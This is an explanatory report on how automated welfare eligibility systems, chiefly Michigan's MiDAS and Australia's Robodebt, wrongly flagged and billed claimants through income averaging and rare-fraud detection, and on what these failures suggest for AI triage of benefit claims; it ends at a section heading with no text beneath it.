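# What past failures of automated welfare eligibility predict about AI triage in mass unemployment

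## How benefit eligibility is decided and how automation can get it wrong

Governments use automated eligibility systems to decide, or help officials decide, who can receive a welfare benefit, how much they receive and whether they must pay money back. The simplest systems add up wages and apply a formula. Others look for fraud or rank claims for inspection, and the newest use generative AI to read documents and draft decisions. Agencies adopted these systems to pay people faster, save on staff and recover money, but several agencies wrongly accused or cut off thousands of people. The best-known cases are Michigan's unemployment agency, the Australian debt scheme known as Robodebt, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

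Mass unemployment would intensify these pressures. Agencies would face more claims than their staff could read, and AI could triage them by sorting out which to pay at once, which to check first and which to leave waiting. Whether past failures predict what would happen then depends on what caused them. In some cases the computer applied a faulty rule, while in others the program worked as designed and the harm came from a law, a budget target or an official who ignored warnings.

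### From application to appeal

Unemployment insurance in the United States is a good example of the usual sequence because the states run it under federal rules that spell out each step. A claimant (a person who applies for or receives a benefit) applies online or by phone. The agency then works out the entitlement. In Minnesota, it mails a notice of the weekly amount, according to the State of Minnesota's *Application process*. To qualify, a claimant must have earned enough in an earlier period, have lost the job for an acceptable reason, and be available for work and looking for it.

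A computer can check the wage condition by arithmetic on the records employers file, as long as those records are correct. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, reports that official checks of a sample of paid claims in Georgia found that the wage records were correct only half the time. An employer who misclassifies an employee as an independent contractor reports no wages for that person. Determining why someone lost a job is harder to automate, because the worker and the employer may give different accounts and someone has to judge between them.

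Doubts about eligibility can also arise after payments begin. The Washington State Employment Security Department's *When we have questions about your claim* calls such a doubt an "issue" and says it may come from an employer, a government database or the claimant's own weekly answers. The agency then sends a questionnaire, generally with 10 days to reply. Software can raise the issue, send the questionnaire and track the deadline. It can also stop payments, but federal law limits this. In *California Department of Human Resources v. Java* (1971), the US Supreme Court required states to pay at the earliest feasible stage after giving both worker and employer a chance to be heard. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015), a letter reminding states of their duties, adds that an agency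 must presume that a claimant already receiving benefits is eligible until it decides otherwise.

A later check usually relies on data matching, which compares a claimant's statements with other records, such as tax or employer data. For example, a state may compare its list of claimants with a national directory of newly hired workers. A "hit" shows only that the same person appears in both, and that person may have declared the new job or stopped claiming before it began. Agency staff must therefore confirm the information with the employer or the claimant. Checking a second database does not count as confirmation, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, a set of questions and answers that followed the letter.

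If the agency concludes that it overpaid a claimant, it issues a written decision and the claimant owes the excess. The agency can deduct this debt from later benefits and, unless state law forbids it, can start before the appeal deadline. NELP's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Overpayments and Waivers Definitions* explains that some claimants can ask for a waiver, which leaves the finding in place but excuses them from repaying. If the agency finds fraud, meaning that the claimant deliberately misled it, it adds a penalty. The penalty is 15% of the overpayment in Florida, Georgia and Hawaii, and Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud recovery* also lists possible fines and imprisonment. The claimant can appeal to an impartial tribunal. Even at this stage, software can summarise the file or draft the ruling, as generative AI now does in Nevada.

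An automated decision takes effect without a person judging the case. The 2015 letter barred states from deciding overpayments or fraud without staff input. The later answers allowed a state to issue a non-fraud overpayment decision automatically if it made a reasonable attempt to reach the claimant, the claimant did not respond, and the employer or another party supplied enough information to determine the amount for each week. Fraud findings may never be fully automatic. Under this exception, claimants can lose human review of an overpayment decision because they did not respond, and people fail to answer official letters for ordinary reasons, such as having moved.

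### Rules, risk scores and generative AI

Automation covers technologies that fail in quite different ways. The oldest combines fixed rules with data matching. Officials or contractors write a rule, such as "open a case whenever taxed wages exceed declared wages", and the computer applies it to every record. The program does not learn from past cases. It goes wrong when the records are wrong or the rule departs from the law, and it then repeats the same mistake for everyone the rule affects. But anyone with the rule and the file can redo the calculation and find the fault.

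Most of the famous failures were of this simple sort, including Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system, MiDAS. According to an advocacy group cited in States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), MiDAS flagged any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud, and a rule like that does not require artificial intelligence.

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate used to rank claimants by how likely their claims are to be wrong or fraudulent. Developers fit the model to past cases whose outcomes the agency knows, to find characteristics associated with errors. A high score therefore means that a claimant resembles those in earlier cases with errors, and is not evidence of anything this claimant did. Because an agency mostly knows the outcomes of claims it chose to investigate, the score can also reflect whom it tended to suspect in the past. The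 Dutch tax authority used a risk score alongside a very harsh law, and the city of Amsterdam later tried to build a fair risk score. Agencies normally use a score to decide whom to check, so the harm it does depends heavily on what happens to people after they are flagged.

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, can read payslips and letters, summarise a file or draft a decision for a benefits office. Michigan's health department has begun using an AI case reader, built on Google's Vertex AI platform, to check food aid cases line by line before benefits are paid. The department told States Newsroom that its eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. Generative AI can misread a document or state a fact that is not in the file, and its mistakes are hard to spot because they are written as fluently as the rest of the text. Whether staff catch them depends heavily on automation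 bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough.

An agency can also chain these tools. A language model might extract the wage from a payslip, a fixed rule might compare it with the wage the claimant declared, and a risk score might determine which mismatches are investigated. If the language model misread a digit, the investigator would see a discrepancy with a high risk score.

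### Two errors and who bears them

An eligibility decision may grant, refuse, reduce, stop or reclaim a benefit. The agency can mistakenly pay someone who is not entitled or refuse someone who is. The government bears the cost of a wrongful payment, at least at first. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), published by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), estimates that DWP overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of spending, in the financial year ending in 2026. DWP recovered about £1.2 billion. Recovery moves the cost to the claimant, who may have made no mistake and may have spent the money long ago.

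A wrongful denial harms the claimant immediately. Even a successful appeal takes weeks, and O'Rourke points out that the person still has to pay rent and utility bills during that time. Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of all American unemployment denials were improper, according to O'Rourke's account of federal data. The figure comes from an official programme that each year reinvestigates at least 150 denials of each main type in every state, using new interviews.

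Yet the official accounts clearly measure the money involved in wrongful payments but not in wrongful denials. American unemployment insurance overpaid 12.65% of its spending and underpaid 0.50% in the 2025 reporting year, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*. Those rates come from a sample of payments, so they exclude anyone the agency refused outright. The separate review of denials doesn't estimate the lost benefits. O'Rourke notes that a 1998 pilot study did, and estimated them at over 3% of all regular state benefits paid.

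The gap is wider in SNAP, the American food aid programme. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put SNAP's payment error rate at 10.62% for fiscal 2025. The rate counts overpayments and underpayments. It does not count wrongful rejections, as the Brookings Institution observed in an analysis that States Newsroom cites. A 2025 federal law nevertheless makes states pay a share of benefits that depends on this rate. A state can therefore reject eligible applicants whose cases look doubtful without raising its error rate.

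With the same information, a stricter test pays fewer people who do not qualify but refuses more who do. Only better information, such as an actual payslip instead of an estimate, can reduce both errors.

### Overpayment and fraud

An overpayment is money paid to a claimant beyond what the rules allow, whoever caused the mistake, while fraud requires intent. The federal guidance quoted in NELP's *Understanding and Improving Overpayment Waivers for Federal and State Unemployment Insurance Benefits* defines eligibility fraud as giving false information to receive benefits for which one would not otherwise qualify. It treats identity fraud, the use of another person's details, separately. According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *What is an unemployment overpayment?*, a claimant who failed to report earnings by mistake must repay the money, and one who did so on purpose must also pay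 a penalty.

The proportions of fraud and error vary between programmes. The U.S. Department of Labor states that most improper payments in American unemployment insurance are not due to fraud. In Britain, DWP attributes most of its overpayments to fraud, which accounts for 2.2% of spending, against 0.6% for claimants' honest errors and 0.4% for officials' errors. But the British fraud figure is less certain than it looks. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) makes clear that suspicion of intent is enough for an overpayment to count as fraud in these statistics. If a claimant does not supply the requested evidence and the claim ends, the statisticians assume fraud unless a review after four months indicates otherwise. When DWP began to check the evidence of people who later claimed again, this change alone cut the previous year's fraud estimate for Universal Credit,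 the main working-age benefit, by £130 million.

A data match shows only that there is a discrepancy. Someone then has to find out whether the agency paid too much and, if so, whether the claimant intended it. In its 2015 letter, the Department of Labor reserved fraud findings for staff because they depend on credibility and intent. In practice, officials easily conflate these steps. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators in March 2026 that the AI case reader could find the cases most likely to contain a payment error, and then described these as the ones "most likely for fraud".

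### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector wrongly flags many honest claims when fraud is rare. Suppose that 2% of 1,000,000 claims are fraudulent, a share known as the base rate. (DWP's 2.2% is similar, but it is a share of money, not claims.) Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and clears 95% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
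| Fraudulent claims | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| All claims | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags 67,000 claims, of which 18,000 (about 27%) are fraudulent. The other 49,000 are false positives, meaning honest claims marked as fraudulent. A vendor could truthfully advertise the detector as 94.9% accurate because it classifies 949,000 of the million claims correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

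In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of fraud that the detector catches and *c* the share of honest claims that it clears, then

share of flags that are right = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

Catching more fraud barely increases the share of flags that are correct. Raising *s* to 100% brings that share only to 29%, while clearing 99% of honest claims instead of 95% brings it to 65%. The original detector does far worse where fraud is rarer. At a base rate of 0.5%, about 8% of its flags are correct.

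Something similar happened with a British model that picked out housing benefit claims for review. In the pilot, two in three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. Over three years of real use, only one in three did, according to figures that Big Brother Watch obtained from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and published in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). More than 200,000 people were investigated although their claims were in order, The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported. These figures count wrong payments of any kind, so the share of flagged claims that involved fraud was the same or lower. The model was still of some use, because flagged claims seem to have been wrong more often than average. DWP's own survey for the year ending in 2025 found that about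 20 in 100 housing benefit claims were overpaid or underpaid.

The harm from 49,000 false positives depends on what the agency does with a flag. If a caseworker reviews the file and clears the flag, the review takes staff time and may cause some delay. If the agency stops payment until the claimant proves innocence, the same detector causes 49,000 wrongful denials.

### How averaging creates a debt

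The other recurring fault is income averaging, which requires no statistics. It treats earnings over a long period as if the person had earned the same amount each week. For example, a woman might earn 2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose her job, and spend the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She truthfully reports zero income each fortnight she is on benefit, and the tax office correctly records 26,000 for the year.

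A program that divides 26,000 by 26 assigns her earnings of 1,000 to every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Suppose the benefit is 600 a fortnight and falls by half of any earnings above 100. On the averaged figure she was due only 150, so the program calculates an overpayment of 450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or 5,850 in all. She owes nothing, because both records are correct and she earned all her wages in months when she made no claim.

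Robodebt averaged a person's income whenever they did not answer or could not explain the difference, although Australian law based entitlement on the income actually received in each fortnight. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme made this point in passages reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It also noted that officials had earlier used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the result was accurate. American rules are stricter. Under the Department of Labor's answers, a state may not prove an overpayment by spreading quarterly wages over the weeks of the quarter. It may average wages within a single pay period of up to a month, but only after trying to get the weekly figures from both the claimant and the employer, and it must give the claimant a chance to rebut the result.

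Averaging does damage when earnings vary, and Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, found that hardly any claimants had steady earnings. In an article on Austaxpolicy, he reports that among recipients with earnings, income stayed stable over a financial year for less than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% on the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it was over 200 Australian dollars a fortnight above or below their average.

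## Michigan's MiDAS: automatic fraud findings against the unemployed, 2013 to 2015

Income averaging also created false debts in Michigan, where the unemployment agency went further and treated the supposed debtors as frauds. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), issued tens of thousands of fraud findings, most without a person judging the case. The agency later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them.

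### A fund in debt and a search for fraud

After the 2008 financial crisis, Michigan's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3%, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, a University of Michigan summary). In March 2011 the state's Auditor General criticised the agency for missing overpayments and fraud while it struggled with the flood of claims. The auditor put the cost at $260 million (Pluta, 2011, *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office*). The agency disputed some of the alleged fraud.

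Carr presents these troubles as the reason the state hired private companies to automate the work. The dates in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit over MiDAS, only partly fit this account. The consultancy CSG Government Solutions was already managing the project in about February 2010, a year before the audit, but the state signed the main software contract, with FAST Enterprises, five months after it. The system cost $47 million, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Kohl, a law professor who had represented accused claimants, adds in the case study *Automated Stategraft* that the state laid off many staff as it computerised their work.

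CSG also advised the agency on catching fraud. It recommended averaging a claimant's earnings when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too punitive, and to remove the answers on its questionnaire that led to innocent outcomes. But CSG wanted the questionnaire to state the suspected overpayment and the possible penalty, and it wanted an examiner to review each decision the computer proposed. An examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval. The agency adopted the averaging and a more incriminating questionnaire, but it left out those details and let the computer issue findings without an examiner's review.

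### From a mismatch to seized wages

The judge in *Cahoo* reconstructed the process from documents and testimony. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with the wages their employers reported. When the two disagreed, or when an employee opened a case after an employer's complaint, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Clay, 2019), a federal appeals judge's opinion from an earlier stage of the lawsuit, reproduces the possible answers, which included "I needed the money" and "I did not understand how to report my earnings or separation reason". The questionnaire gave no details of the suspected fraud.

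Online claimants had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. MiDAS then applied a "logic tree", a fixed set of branching rules that the agency had written. The software could not establish intent, but its rules counted failing to reply as deliberate fraud. They treated certain answers on the form the same way, even when the claimant denied any intention to deceive.

MiDAS next generated two notices with the same title and form number. The first explained why the agency thought it had overpaid. The second accused the claimant of deception, without giving grounds, and ended benefits on any active claim. An attached list demanded repayment and a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, depending on whether the overpayment reached $500. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the software sent a demand that included interest, then began intercepting the claimant's state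 and federal tax refunds. If those did not cover the debt, the agency garnished the claimant's wages.

State law, not the software, set the size of the penalty. In *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, Gerdes (2016) calculated that a $6,000 overpayment could become a $30,000 debt, compared with $6,900 under the 15% penalty that some other states charge. Bankruptcy offered little relief because the agency usually asked the court to keep the debt in force, arguing that it arose from fraud.

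Khadija Cole's case shows how averaging and the default finding worked together. In February 2015 MiDAS sent a questionnaire about unreported wages to her online account, and she did not answer. The agency then found that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014, which suggests that the figure was an average. MiDAS charged her $362 for each of 13 weeks, or $4,706, and added an $18,824 penalty. Cole testified that she never received the questionnaire or the finding. She later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her true weekly earnings remain unclear.

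### Old claims and missing documents

When MiDAS went live, the agency also used it to search six years of earlier claims for fraud, according to Michigan Public (2017). The search reached back to 2007, before the worst of the recession. People were much less likely to respond about claims this old, because those who had long since found work had no reason to check a benefits account, and many had moved.

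Kristen Mendyk stopped claiming benefits in March 2012. In November 2013 the agency sent a questionnaire to her former address, found her guilty of fraud when she did not reply, and took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds over the next few years. During that time, the post office returned several of the agency's letters. Mendyk accepted that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake, an explanation the logic tree could not take into account.

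The agency's files were also often incomplete. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted *Detroit Free Press* investigation, reports that some records were lost or corrupted when the agency moved them from its 30-year-old mainframe. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had truthfully reported that he quit his job. The agency refused him benefits for that reason but later accused him of fraud. At his hearing the agency's representative conceded that he had not committed fraud, and in April 2014 the judge blamed a glitch in MiDAS. Another claimant, Nathan Gazza, had faxed his form to the agency, which stored faxes in an archive that MiDAS could not read. It is unclear how many fraud findings these faults explain, since the agency would neither confirm nor deny a problem with the transfer.

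### The audits and the end of automatic findings

Judges were therefore overturning fraud findings because of missing data more than a year before the agency stopped issuing them automatically. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. In August 2015 the agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ordered an end to automatic fraud findings after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The U.S. Department of Labor told her in September that an automated system may not make such findings. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules, but in November the department formally concluded that Michigan had broken them. The agency kept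 MiDAS but had staff make the fraud findings, and it was still using the system when claims surged again during the pandemic.

The Auditor General published two critical reports in 2016. The February report covered MiDAS itself. Judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed, and 21% of the agency's other decisions, as FOX 17 reported. The other 92% of fraud findings included cases that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so not all of them were proven errors. The backlog of appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The April report covered services to claimants. The auditor concluded that the agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least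 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that poor notice had prevented people from appealing in time.

Few claimants appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that claimants never appealed 62,784 fraud cases from the period, while 4,955, or about 7% of the total, were decided on appeal. Errors in the unappealed cases would have stood if the agency had not reopened the files itself.

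### The state's own review

The agency reviewed its fraud findings under pressure. The state agreed to the review, and to suspend collection, in a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*. The federal government could also have withheld $100 million in funding if the agency refused to re-examine the findings, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*. The agency published its full results in August 2017. The review covered unappealed cases involving 49,910 people from October 2013 to August 2015.

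| Who decided the original case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

The better-known reversal rate of 93% comes from the agency's initial review of over 22,000 computer decisions, according to Gielczyk (2019) in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, a brief for the Michigan House of Representatives. If the final count of 40,195 includes all of these decisions, the agency reversed roughly 75% of the rest. Kohl nevertheless applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings, and Clay's opinion attributes it to the Auditor General, perhaps because it was confused with the 92% of appealed findings that judges did not uphold.

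The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), lists reasons for the reversals in cases that involved staff. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding was based on wages averaged over a whole quarter, a practice the U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5%, the relevant information had arrived after the decision and was already on file, and in 5% there had been no overpayment.

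A reversal did not necessarily mean the claimant was right. The agency reversed a finding based on averaging unless the employer supplied wages for each week, which employers often failed to do. Some of these claimants may have worked in the weeks they claimed, but the agency had no acceptable evidence of it.

The agency said in its August statement that most people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. It gave no number, and it had an interest in presenting its mistakes this way. The account is still plausible because computer-only cases made up more than three-quarters of all reversals, even though averaging explained most reversals in the other group. A legal scholar also told Undark that most overpayments come from mistakes workers or employers make on forms (*Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*).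 If the agency is right, its most common error was to treat a genuine overpayment as fraud and add a penalty of up to four times the amount.

### Whether human review helped

The gap between 85% and 44% may overstate or understate how much investigators reduced errors, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random, and its published results do not explain how it chose. If it referred the cases with stronger evidence, fewer would have failed on review even without the investigators' work. If it referred the more doubtful ones, the investigators may have reduced errors by more than the gap.

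It is also unclear how much judgment the investigators exercised. Staff could make fraud findings by applying the same logic trees as the software, according to the U.S. District Court, and a claimant's failure to respond then led to the same result as in an automated case. It was not even always clear whether a person or the software had made a decision. An agency witness attributed the findings in Mendyk's case to an examiner, but the computer log listed the last steps as the software's, completed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

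The 44% is striking by itself, however, because it represents nearly 10,000 fraud findings that investigators had handled and the agency later withdrew. Involving staff was clearly not enough to make the findings reliable, especially while the agency told investigators to average wages and treat silence as guilt.

### The penalty fund

Repaid benefits went back into the fund that pays the unemployed, while penalties and interest went into a separate state account. Gielczyk reports that the account's balance rose from $3.1 million in the 2011 fiscal year to $160.1 million in 2018. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, attributes the growth up to 2016 largely to money wrongly collected from workers.

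The yearly figures make that doubtful. The account also receives penalties and interest from employers who pay their contributions late. Its balance had already reached $35.1 million just before MiDAS started, and it kept growing partly because the state spent little from it. Annual revenue more than doubled, from $26.7 million in the last fiscal year before MiDAS to $61.0 million in 2016. The account took in $138 million over the first three fiscal years with MiDAS. After its review, the agency refunded $20.8 million, about 15% of that sum. Democratic lawmakers saw "little transparency" in how the agency had calculated the refund figure, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*. Gielczyk says the share of the increase that came from wrongly accused claimants is unknown.

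In 2015 the legislature allowed the state to spend money from the account on job training, and in the 2018 fiscal year the account replaced $14.5 million of general tax revenue. Carr lists raising revenue among the purposes of MiDAS. But this wider spending began only after the agency had stopped making automatic findings, so it is weak evidence that officials designed the system to generate penalties.

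Michigan Legislature's *HB4982* (2016) requires additional notice and examination before a fraud finding. According to Kohl, the legislature also cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%, which is still among the highest in the country.

### Cahoo and Bauserman in the courts

Patti Jo Cahoo owed a $28,380 penalty on an alleged $7,095 overpayment after failing to answer a questionnaire in her online account. She and four others sued agency officials and the contractors in federal court, claiming violations of their constitutional right to due process, which includes notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes someone's property. FAST and CSG replied that the agency alone had set the rules. The district court agreed that the agency had the final say, but held in 2020 that the companies were involved closely enough for the case against them to continue.

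In 2019 the federal appeals court let the due process claim against the officials proceed, taking as true the allegation that MiDAS cut off people's benefits without warning. The evidence later showed that the remaining plaintiffs had stopped receiving benefits before the findings, and that the agency had sent them notices months or years before it took any money. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the appeals court granted immunity to the last two supervisors because no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. It left open whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. Ferguson (2023) reported in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* that the judges were divided and sharply criticised the state's use of the system. The district court had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, so a victory would have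 compensated only a handful of people.

Grant Bauserman sued the agency itself in the state courts. He had protested a demand for $19,910 on time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving the protest. Three weeks after he sued that September, the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned his money.

The state argued that Bauserman had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit ran from the seizure of the money, not from the agency's decision. This saved his claim but excluded everyone from whom the agency had first collected before 9 March 2015. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the court held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of its constitution if they had no other adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenting judges argued that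 only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test that allows damages in some cases, but would have refused them in this one.

That October, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the class action (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*). A judge approved the settlement in January 2024 for about 3,200 people, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). That is an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency's review had covered nearly 50,000 people. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated a fraud finding as final if the claimant had missed the 30-day deadline, even if the notice had never arrived, and was still garnishing some of these people's wages.

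## Australia's Robodebt: unlawful debts from averaged income, 2015 to 2019

In July 2015, Australia began demanding money from current and former welfare claimants based on averaged income from tax records. By November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averaging alone, the scheme, known as Robodebt, had raised about A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* in Mortgage Business.

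The fullest account comes from Catherine Holmes's Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, which reported in July 2023. Holmes concluded that the averaging was inaccurate and unlawful, and that officials had concealed legal advice against it. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) summarizes her detailed findings.

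### What changed in 2015

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and collected debts, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law and policy behind them.

For years, Human Services had compared claimants' declared earnings with tax records. It reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of an overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, asked the claimant about the difference and, if the answer did not explain it, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers seldom averaged income, and Holmes considered the practice legitimate when other evidence supported the result.

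Under Robodebt, Human Services could base a debt on the annual income an employer had reported to the tax office, and its officers no longer had to confirm that income with the employer. If the claimant did not explain a discrepancy, the system averaged the income over the period the employer had given. Claimants now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some claimants did not want a former employer to learn that they had been on benefits.

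The promised savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Human Services left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online, and told compliance officers to send callers back to the website.

The first round was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, more than 14 times the number that officers would previously have reviewed for those years. The planners seem to have assumed that the unreviewed discrepancies represented uncollected debts, but Holmes thought the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money.

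### From a tax record to a debt collector

Suppose the woman in the earlier averaging example had claimed benefit in Australia in 2011–12. She worked for half the year and truthfully declared no earnings while on benefit for the other half. Her employer reported her pay to the tax office and gave the whole financial year as her period of employment, as employers were allowed to do.

In late 2016 the system compares the tax record with her declarations and finds a discrepancy. It sends a letter to her old address, or to an online government account that she stopped checking when she left benefits. She does not reply, so the system averages her income and calculates that she received 5,850 too much. It adds a 10% "recovery fee" of 585, for a total debt of 6,435. This penalty requires proof that she failed to report a change in income, but nobody has looked for any.

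Her debt notice does not explain the calculation. Human Services would deduct the debt from her payments if she were still on benefit, but since she is not, it expects her to arrange repayments. When she does not, it sends the debt to an outside collector and can also take her tax refund. Many people first heard about their debt from the collector.

Replying to the letter might not have helped her. The letter asked people to confirm their employer and income for the stated period. Many confirmed because the annual total was correct, and the system then averaged that total without warning them. By 27 January 2017, Human Services had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

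The software also sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name. But the main error, averaging income, did not depend on software. Staff had already applied the same rule in the manual programme that began in July 2015, a year before the online system opened. In early 2017 the government required a manual step before any averaging, but the resulting debts were still unlawful. As in Michigan, human involvement did little good when the agency told its staff to follow a bad rule.

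Human Services defended the system by noting that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. That figure understated the problem because the department counted debts based on averaged income as successes. After it redesigned the process in 2017, about 48% of the people who received a letter had no debt. Averaging still contributed to 52% to 66% of the debts it raised, depending on the year.

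### How averaging disappeared from the budget papers

The coalition government that took office in September 2013 had made budget control and debt reduction priorities. Human Services' compliance branch was under pressure to handle more cases, and in June 2014 its officials proposed averaging tax data on a large scale. They believed a section of the Social Security Act already allowed this, but the two who developed the idea were not lawyers, and the section permitted averaging only in specific circumstances.

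In late 2014, Social Services' in-house lawyers advised that debts based on averaging over a year "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The department's policy staff added that the amounts could be wrong. In Human Services' own analysis that year, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated manually, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary.

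Parliament could have changed the law, but only by altering, years afterwards, the basis on which people had received their benefits, and Holmes thought this would certainly have met opposition. In January 2015 Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of payment integrity, removed all references to averaging and new legislation from a draft briefing for ministers. After further exchanges with Social Services, the version sent in February again stated that legislation was needed, but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt* quotes this passage, along with the estimate that the measure would save A$1.2 billion.

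Scott Morrison, the new minister for social services and later prime minister, had said publicly that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". On 20 February he signed a briefing approving further work. By 3 March officials had prepared a budget proposal that left out averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The version sent to a cabinet committee said that the way of assessing income would not change. Yet it covered the same 866,857 cases and projected nearly the same savings, A$1.1 billion. Holmes therefore found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved thought officials had abandoned averaging or fixed the legal problem. The committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

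The May budget included Robodebt in a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The package also assigned federal police officers to a welfare fraud taskforce, and the government often mentioned the taskforce and Robodebt together. Holmes wrote that, on the evidence she heard, the amount of welfare fraud was "miniscule".

### Promised and actual savings

The government later extended the scheme to more financial years and raised its savings target. The Royal Commission compared the amounts budgeted from 2014–15 to 2021–22 with the estimated results.

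| | A$ million |
|---|---:|
| Savings budgeted | 4,772 |
| Savings achieved | 406 |
| Cost of setting up, running and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost to the government | 565 |

The government achieved about 8.5% of the savings it had budgeted for, and spent A$2.39 for every dollar saved. Its planners had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. Human Services had to hire many temporary staff to deal with the large number of people who could not use the online system. Holmes doubted that every debt was large enough to cover the cost of recovering it, even when people did owe something.

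One of these problems had already appeared in May and June 2015, when Human Services tested the manual process on 2,600 people. About 60% did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, but according to an email, Withnell had decided not to send it on. Holmes could not establish whether Campbell learned of the results another way.

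### Warnings from staff and claimants

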